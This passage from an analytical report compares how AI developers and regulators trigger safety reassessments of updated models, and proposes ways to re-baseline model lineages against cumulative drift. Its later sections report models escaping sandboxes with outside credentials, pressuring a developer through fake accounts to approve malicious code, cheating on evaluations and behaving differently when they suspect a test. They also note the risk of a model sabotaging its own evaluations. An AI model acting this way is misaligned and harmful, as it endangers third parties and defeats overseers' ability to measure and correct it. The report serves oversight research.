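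For public models, the test is also based only on capability, so an update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would not require a separate analysis. The change might not be covered until the next Risk Report. That could take about seven months, because a report may describe the models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. For internal models, Anthropic uses a better test, based on whether the risks have significantly increased.

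Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies each grouping. This avoids repetition, but it relies on judgements of similarity, which can mislead in a long chain of models, because each can resemble the one before while the last differs greatly from the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. The other three concern experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Experience with earlier models is legitimate evidence, but it weakens as newer models become less like them.

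Anthropic set a clearer fixed reference when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. The company says it promised then to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Because the reference is a named model, a series of small improvements cannot move it.

### Fixed thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes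 how the company was still applying the 2025 version in September to its new model, Astra, which it judged to be its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Some of these thresholds use a particular year as a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, it asks how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with how they worked in 2024. If OpenAI runs the tests, a model that reached a threshold through many small changes is treated the same as one that reached it in a single large change.

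OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, significant changes to how it deploys an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. The last category is slightly circular, because OpenAI needs some measurement of an update before it can know that the gain was unexpectedly large. OpenAI addresses this with automated tests that it can run often, and it periodically runs deeper studies to check that those tests work.

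Thresholds also protect only against the listed dangers. The harm from the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did not depend on the model coming near any threshold.

Google DeepMind uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before its first public release. It assesses later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The framework does not set a number for "materially" or specify whether staff should measure the improvement from the previous version or from the last one they assessed. Measuring from the last assessed version would limit how far small improvements could add up without a new assessment, while measuring from the previous version would not.

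Both companies once had numerical triggers as well. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. All three companies have since replaced numerical triggers with judgments about the changes.

### Reviews at each stage of OpenAI's process

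In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff, and release to the public. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. One method replays records of past internal coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI runs more tests before public release and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews alerts from the period of staff use for signs that the underlying behaviour has changed. An internal safety group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board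 oversees them.

The trigger here is a change in where people use the model. This makes sense because the same model can do more damage with access to company systems or millions of users. But it is unclear how the trigger applies to small updates to a model that is already public. Each update needs one review before staff use it and another before its public release if OpenAI treats it as a new model, but neither if OpenAI treats it as the same model at the same stage.

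OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes an earlier trigger. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow.

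### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with a particular use. A system is high-risk if its use is sensitive, such as screening job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

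A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work in a similar way.

This definition refers back to the initial assessment, but it describes a single change and has no rule for adding several together. A provider could argue that none of twenty small changes affected compliance. But a system has to keep meeting the requirements throughout its life, so the provider would break the law once the combined changes made the system fail one of them. This would be hard to notice because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy rather than a specific number.

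The passage of time triggers a reassessment only for some high-risk systems. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. But providers can assess most of the uses listed in the Act themselves, and a self-assessment has no expiry date.

### When a modified general-purpose model gets a new provider

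The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a developer does after starting the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update by the original developer therefore does not create a new model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The Commission expected few companies to cross it at first.

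The guidelines describe this test for a single modification and do not explain how to treat a series. Suppose a company modifies the model four times, using 10% of the original computing power each time. Each modification is well below a third, but the total is 40%. Unless the company has to add them up, it could keep making modifications of this size indefinitely without becoming the provider.

Computing power is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on about 5,000 medical examples lowered a Llama 2 model's safety score by 13 points. If each example contained 500 tokens (short pieces of text), one pass through them would cover 2.5 million tokens. Llama 2's original training covered about two trillion, or 800,000 times as many. A fine-tuner could therefore remove much of a model's safety training while using far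 less computing power than the EU's threshold.

The Commission reasonably answers that the test was designed to determine who takes on a provider's duties, not to measure danger. A lower threshold would impose those duties on thousands of small firms that make harmless adjustments. But under these rules, a harmful modification by an outside company may trigger no new assessment.

### The EU Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

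The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show they are meeting these duties.

Under the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined this justification. Further training, new tools or a serious incident could undermine it. If the developer deliberately makes a change that materially undermines the justification, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

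This is a good rule for drift because the question is whether an earlier argument still applies to the present model, and a developer cannot answer that properly by looking only at the latest update. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop being valid. It treats a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and prompts may reveal more later. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, updates are required if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

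The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if no single change was material. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

A reference model must generally have undergone the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about it to make a proper comparison. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different dangers, scores no higher on simple tests of relevant capabilities, and has no other known difference that would increase the risk. Developers may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially add to the risk. Qualifying models are exempt from some duties, such as independent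 outside testing.

The reference does not have to be the first model in the family. If a slightly more capable model also completes the full assessment, it could become the reference for the next one, and the disregarded increases in capability could add up. This is safer than a chain of medical devices because each new reference model completes the full assessment, but the developer would be relying on its own tests for longer.

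### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law lets developers decide which modifications are substantial, and therefore which ones require a new report, but those above the revenue threshold must explain how they decide in a published safety framework.

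SB 53 adds up the computation used in successive changes to determine whether a model is covered, but this total doesn't affect when the developer must report on the model again. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore be covered after two updates of 6 × 10^24 operations each.

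Large developers in California must review their frameworks every year, but the review does not require them to retest their models. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, though they do not have to carry out a new assessment each time.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it has the same trigger, a new or substantially modified model. A developer could therefore use one definition of "substantially" for both laws, but a weak definition would create the same gap under both.

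### Twelve small updates under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then updates it every month for a year. Each update raises the model's score on a cyberattack skills test by 2 points and lowers the share of harmful requests it refuses by 1 percentage point. The developer considers a 10-point gain on that test significant. It publishes a Risk Report every six months, but publishes an analysis of a small update only if a rule requires one.

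The table shows what would happen under Anthropic's policy and under two definitions that a developer might adopt in California. One definition compares each version with the version before it, and the other compares it with the last version that had a transparency report.

| Update | Cyberattack score | Harmful requests refused | Anthropic's policy | California, compared with predecessor | California, compared with last reported version |
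|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 98% | Risk Report | Report | Report |
| 1 | 42 | 97% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 50 | 93% | Separate analysis | – | Report |
| 6 | 52 | 92% | Risk Report | – | – |
| 10 | 60 | 88% | – | – | Report |
| 11 | 62 | 87% | Separate analysis | – | – |
| 12 | 64 | 86% | Risk Report | – | – |

Under the first California definition, the developer publishes nothing new all year, even though the score has risen by 24 points. Under the second, it publishes two reports. The developer would have to explain both definitions in its framework, but a reader might easily miss the difference between them.

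Anthropic's policy produces four reviews. If the developer instead published a short analysis with every update, each new version would be only 2 points above the last one analysed, so the gap would no longer be larger at the fifth and eleventh updates. The Risk Reports would still come after six and twelve months.

The fall in refusals does not by itself trigger a new safety assessment under Anthropic's policy, because the test for public models concerns capability. The Risk Reports should show the fall, since Anthropic requires evidence about the behaviour of each model they cover, but only if the latest version is tested. A developer that grouped the twelve versions as similar and relied on tests of the first would report that the model refused 98% of harmful requests when the true figure was 86%.

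### Objections to the thresholds and the companies' reasons

Companies object to testing every update mainly because thorough tests are slow. If a full assessment takes six weeks and updates appear every two weeks, three assessments will always be under way at once. Anthropic found that its old three-month testing interval forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. It also points out that one analysis can cover a broad category of models, so each release does not need its own.

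OpenAI faces the same problem because it can now improve its models with less training and so release them more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI acknowledges that its automated tests measure danger only approximately, and it supplements them with expert testing and outside evaluations.

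There is a good case for giving small updates lighter tests, but the cost of testing is a weak reason for using a rolling comparison. Once a developer has run an automated test on a new version, comparing its score with that of the last fully assessed version takes almost no extra work. The full assessment that might follow is the expensive part.

Critics also object to how much discretion companies have. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold, or if it had added the required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced such firm commitments in 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace of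 development.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published when the new policy appeared, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. Both points are fair, and together they show the limits of any voluntary trigger. A company can change or replace its policy when the rules become inconvenient, so a fixed reference within that policy offers little protection.

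A trigger also needs a consequence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a model that reached a Critical threshold. The framework did require OpenAI to stop further development until it had set out suitable safeguards, but it left OpenAI to decide which safeguards would be enough, possibly when it already had a valuable model waiting for release.

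### The rules compared

In this table, "added together" means that a series of small changes can trigger a review even if no single change would.

| Rules | What is the new model compared with? | Are successive changes added together? | Does time alone force a fresh look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | All models with published risk analyses; Risk Reports estimate absolute risk | Yes, until the next published analysis | Yes, every 3–6 months |
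| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Fixed capability thresholds | In effect, if OpenAI tests the update | No fixed interval |
| OpenAI, 2026 stage reviews | Requirements for the next stage | Only when a model changes stage | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Fixed capability levels; starting point for measuring improvement unclear | Unclear | No fixed interval |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Initial assessment and legal requirements | No explicit rule | Only when an outside certificate expires |
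| EU guidelines, modifications by other companies | Computing power used to train the original | No explicit rule | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Justification in the latest Model Report | Yes, if the total materially undermines the justification | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides | No, though frameworks need annual review |
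| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer decides | Developer decides | No, though frameworks need annual review |

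## How could an AI model lineage be re-baselined?

A model lineage is a family of AI models linked by inherited weights or training data. To re-baseline one, a developer would assess the current model afresh and make it the new fixed reference. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure, but recent proposals about AI and robotics include several parts of one, and other industries already use most of the rest. The procedure should catch steady deterioration in qualities that the developer measures well, but it is much less dependable when models can recognise a test.

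### What to keep, record and limit

The developer starts by keeping one fully assessed version in working order as the fixed reference. To rerun it later, staff need the weights as well as the system prompt, tools, filters, questions, time limit and grader, because all of these affect the test score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict the results of actions, proposes testing each update on frozen sets of ordinary and stressful cases, then trying it in limited use before giving it full authority. Comparing every update with one assessed version is an idea from outside that paper, and it resembles the proposal to measure an aircraft's accumulated change against a fully assessed design.

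The developer also records every change since the reference. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that revise their own learning methods, suggests logging which checks staff ran on which version of each component. When a component changes, the checks that depended on it count as stale. Under this rule, Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS would have become stale as soon as engineers added the low-speed settings.

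The developer then sets a separate cumulative limit for each safety measure, because in a single combined score an improvement in honesty could hide a fall in refusals. Cumulative limits come mainly from other industries, such as the guideline doses in nuclear reviews. However, the SafeAnchor method already retrains a model if its refusal rate falls too far below the original. It is also sensible to set a ceiling on total loss that stays the same when the reference changes, since each re-baselining would otherwise allow the same loss again.

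### What should trigger a full reassessment?

Because a cumulative limit misses changes that nobody measures, a developer needs other triggers as well.

| Trigger | Example | What it can catch | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Harmful compliance 2 points above the reference | Steady drift on a measured quality | FDA guidance on modified devices |
| Number of updates | Twelve updates of any size | Harmful combinations, since twelve changes make 66 pairs | The arithmetic of interactions |
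| Elapsed time | Six months | Drift that no test has revealed | Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice |
| Failed assumption | A supposedly isolated test had internet access | Evidence that no longer applies | Safety-case practice and the EU Code |

The figures are only illustrations, because nobody has the evidence to say that twelve updates is a better number than eight or twenty.

Assumptions can fail without any change to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low in its system card for Mythos 5.1, after disclosing incidents.

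*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more events that can invalidate an earlier safety claim about a robot, including fine-tuning, new tools, new kinds of user and newly discovered hazards. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation when core behaviour changes. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it still requires someone to keep count of the minor changes.

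### Rebuilding the safety case

Once a trigger is met, assessors write a new safety case without citing earlier approvals. They can still use old evidence. For example, a test showing that outsiders could not copy the weights remains useful if the security system is the same. But assessors cannot argue that the model is safe because it resembles an approved one, since that argument let drift build up. A good rule from *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is that safety evidence can be reused only while its assumptions and statistical limits still hold.

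Reassessments would go faster if staff kept the safety case up to date between them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which every piece of evidence carries a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. One of the arguments in the pattern is that a new version is as safe as the one before it. This is a rolling comparison, so a safety case could be up to date and still drift. Developers could fix this by also comparing the new version with the fixed reference.

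Software engineers have methods for updating only the parts of a safety case that a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one that follows the links between a system and its safety argument, then marks each part of the argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. Engineers can often tell which functions depend on a piece of conventional code, but such links are harder to establish for a language model. Fine-tuning a model on medical questions, for example, can change how it responds to requests about weapons. Rechecking everything that depends on the model's behaviour is therefore safer when re-baselining.

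Another difficulty is that a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm will probably expire as the lineage improves. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an adequate understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers recommended that a case state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. They noted that some of these abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them.

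The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. Without a clear boundary, nobody can say whether adding a tool counts as a change to the assessed system.

### A worked lineage

In this invented example, the reference model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and each of twelve updates raises the rate by 0.4 percentage points. The developer allows a rise of up to 0.5 points per update and 2.0 points in total. The last two columns apply if the developer knows the true rates, and the sampling errors are for 1,000 independent test prompts per version.

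| Version | Harmful compliance | Rise since reference | Sampling error of that rise | Step limit of 0.5 | Cumulative limit of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 | 0.66 | Passes | Passes |
| Update 3 | 3.2% | 1.2 | 0.71 | Passes | Passes |
| Update 5 | 4.0% | 2.0 | 0.76 | Passes | Passes, at the limit |
| Update 6 | 4.4% | 2.4 | 0.79 | Passes | Fails |
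| Update 12 | 6.8% | 4.8 | 0.91 | Passes | Fails |

With only the step limit, all twelve updates pass, and the final model complies with harmful requests more than three times as often as the reference model. The cumulative limit blocks the sixth update.

The sampling error is the typical amount by which chance alone would shift the measured difference. For two versions with true rates p and q, each tested on n prompts, it is

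√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

For the first update, this gives a sampling error of 0.66 points, larger than the 0.4-point step itself. The measured rise would exceed the step limit about 44% of the time, compared with 21% for an update that changed nothing. The developer would need about 10,800 prompts per version to make a 0.4-point step twice its sampling error. The total rise after twelve updates is much easier to detect, because 4.8 points is about five times its sampling error.

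Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the error. If an update made the model comply with four more prompts in 1,000 and changed no other answer, the error would fall to about 0.2 percentage points. It would fall less if other answers also changed, some to compliance and some to refusal.

The sixth update is only 0.4 points over the cumulative limit, so a test with 1,000 independent prompts would miss the breach about 30% of the time. A chance error in measuring the reference would do more lasting damage. If staff recorded its rate as 2.4% instead of 2.0%, every later total would be 0.4 points too low. Testing the reference on many more prompts than the updates is therefore worthwhile.

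A stricter developer could approve an update only if the highest plausible total, taken as the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, is within the limit. If the measurements match the true rates, this rule would stop the third update with 1,000 prompts per version and the fifth with 10,000.

The developer can then repair the failed update, abandon it or re-baseline. If lenient assessors accepted the sixth version at 4.4%, a new allowance of 2.0 points would let the next five updates through and stop the twelfth. A second lenient assessment would bring the lineage to 6.8%, the same level it would have ended at with no cumulative limit. A permanent ceiling of 5% would stop the eighth update.

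### Which reference does a branch get?

Real model lineages branch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. Someone using Fable may therefore get answers from three models, and replacing either older model would change the product even if Fable's own weights stayed the same.

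No established rule says how to assign references to branches. One workable set of rules would be as follows.

| How the new model is related | Reference | Allowance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different safeguards | One for the shared weights and one for each complete product | Whatever each has left |
| Further training on a separate branch | The last fully assessed ancestor | Whatever was left where the branch began |
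| Fresh weights, trained on a sibling's output | Both the sibling's reference and that of its own base model | The stricter result on each measure |
| No assessed ancestor | None | None until a full assessment |

In the worked example, a branch started after the third update would have 0.8 points left. If it received a new allowance of 2.0 points, the developer could avoid the limit by giving the next update a different name.

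A model trained on a sibling's output needs two references, one for its base model and one for the sibling, because traits can pass through generated data, as the owl experiments showed. Suppose the base model's reference complied with 3% of harmful requests and the sibling's reference complied with 2%. If the limit is a rise of 2.0 points over either reference, the new model could reach 4%, rather than the 5% that the base model's reference alone would allow. If nobody had fully assessed the sibling, its last assessed ancestor would serve as the reference instead.

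Anthropic (2026) made two comparisons of this kind for Claude Sonnet 5. It rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. It also concluded that Sonnet 5 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, noting that it scored below Mythos 5, a related model, on every automated test. Comparison with a stronger related model gives a useful upper bound on a model's abilities but is a poor guide to its behaviour, since the less capable model may be more willing to do harm.

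A repair to one branch does not automatically carry over to others. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a claim about a successor needs evidence that the successor inherited the change and uses it, and then a new test of the result.

### Comparing the insides of two models

Behavioural tests can miss a change that nobody thought to test for. Model diffing, which compares the internal workings of two models, might reveal it. One tool, a crosscoder, analyses the activity inside both models as they process the same text. It learns a shared dictionary of concepts, with a pattern for each concept in each model. Training may have added a concept that appears only in the newer model. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken that concept's pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

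Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to narrow fine-tuning, whose effects are easy to miss because they are localised. They tested it on ten deliberately altered models, including some that had learned false facts or acquired traits through subliminal learning. The method reliably found internal patterns that caused the new behaviour, although some other kinds of method did equally well. The models had one to nine billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

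Later members of a lineage may also differ in architecture from earlier ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from separate families, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. This method could help re-baseline a model that has fresh weights and inherits from its predecessors only through data.

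Crosscoders can give false alarms. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder may label a concept as new when the older model represents it through a different combination of patterns. A comparison across dozens of updates would probably also find many real differences, most of them harmless. For now, model diffing is better for deciding what to test than for setting a cumulative limit, because nobody knows how much internal change is too much.

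Researchers could study this by planting a trait that grows slowly over fifty updates, then comparing each version with both its predecessor and the fixed reference to see which comparison reveals the trait sooner. Outside assessors would need access to the models' internals to do similar work on commercial lineages. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for such access because models increasingly recognise tests that examine only their answers.

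### An old reference and a more capable model

A fixed reference becomes less informative as models grow more capable. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. If two models comply with the same share of harmful requests, the one better at finding vulnerabilities can do more damage.

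Developers can partly solve this by measuring how often harmful requests get working answers, rather than how often the model complies. Suppose both models comply with 2% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but 10% of the older model's answers would work, compared with 80% of the newer model's. The share of requests that get a working answer has risen from 0.2% to 1.6%.

This does not help with entirely new abilities. If the reference could not carry out a long attack by itself, its record cannot be used to estimate how often it would agree to do so. Assessors then have to judge the new model against an absolute standard, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do with their capability thresholds, because there is no adequate way to compare it with the reference on that ability.

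### Can scores from different versions be compared?

Tests also become less useful over time, because questions can leak into training data and newer models may answer nearly all of them correctly. Models may also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task, which can make them appear to have abilities they lack. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability tests.

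Testers sometimes have to change the test conditions. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. Scores from before these changes are not directly comparable with later ones.

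A developer that can still run the reference model can test it on the new test. If the reference scores 2% on the old test and 5% on a harder one, and the current model scores 7% on the harder one, the fair comparison is a rise of 2 points, not 5. New tests can also reveal faults in old models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. In a later test with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios.

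This answer to worn-out tests is fairly good, but it fails if the models respond differently to the test itself. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios in the same sandbox test, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. That appears to be a huge improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

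Anthropic also looked for awareness of tests in the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, this awareness appeared to influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

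In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's 43% measures something different, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

The effect on a lineage could still be large. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 1% of cases when they act on a suspicion that they are being tested, and in 8% otherwise. If suspicion influences 32% of the older version's cases, its measured rate is 5.8%. If it influences 43% of the newer version's cases, the measured rate is 5.0%. The newer version seems safer by almost a percentage point, even though the two would behave identically in real use. In the worked lineage, a false improvement of that size would hide nearly two updates' worth of deterioration.

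Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness that it was being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Testers can partly address this by making scenarios more realistic, reporting results separately for cases with and without suspicion, or reducing the model's internal signs of suspicion to see whether its behaviour changes. But if a model suspected a test in 96% of cases, 1,000 prompts would leave only about 40 without suspicion. At a misbehaviour rate of 2%, the sampling error for those 40 would be 2.2 percentage points, which is too large for testers to detect most of the changes in the worked example.

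*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the July incident in simulated repeats. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

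Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A worsening score is therefore a good reason to stop, but an improving one may not justify a new reference for the lineage. Nobody yet has an adequate answer to this objection for models like Mythos 5.2.

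### Slow assessments and drift that is already in place

A full assessment takes a long time compared with the gap between releases. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Building a new case and running its tests would take more work.

In the worked example, if the developer released an update every two weeks, six would appear during a three-month assessment and add 2.4 points. By the time assessors approved the new reference, the current model would already be over the limit. The procedure can keep up only if

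drift per update × number of updates during the assessment < cumulative limit

With monthly updates, the drift would be 1.2 points, leaving the current model 0.8 points of its allowance. A developer can improve the odds by starting the assessment when half the allowance is gone, keeping its safety case up to date and correcting known losses as they appear. If these steps are not enough, there is no adequate technical fix, and the developer has to release updates more slowly or accept that some will go out without a valid reference.

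The objection that re-baselining makes past drift official is harder to answer. People who are used to a model at 4.4% may find it acceptable, even though nobody would have approved a jump from 2% to 4.4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes something similar in Anthropic's biology tests. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but wrote that "The frog continues to boil" and doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

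Permanent ceilings help, and so does comparing each new reference with all earlier ones, as the statistical policies do with approved versions. The developer can also publish the total change since the first reference and have some assessors judge the model before they see its predecessors' scores. But people set the ceilings and can raise them. If society or the company has become more tolerant of a risk, testing can't show whether that tolerance is wise or a product of drift.

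### Who should declare a new reference?

Declaring a new reference restarts the cumulative allowance, so a developer that does this alone has a conflict of interest. It would be better for the developer to propose a reference and for an independent body to accept or refuse it. The developer has to be closely involved because it knows the model best and holds the records. But the independent body needs enough access to find mistakes and must be able to publish its conclusions.

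Current reviews fall somewhat short of this. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more access.

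A regulator could make the final decision for the most dangerous models. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' Model Reports, so it would be a natural choice in Europe. The FAA's experience with Boeing is a warning that legal authority achieves little if the regulator has too few specialists and depends on the manufacturer to explain the design.

### When AI systems produce the evidence

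AI systems already do some of the work of assessing other AI systems. OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour by its models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems used to evaluate those same models. A misaligned model in this position could sabotage the tests.

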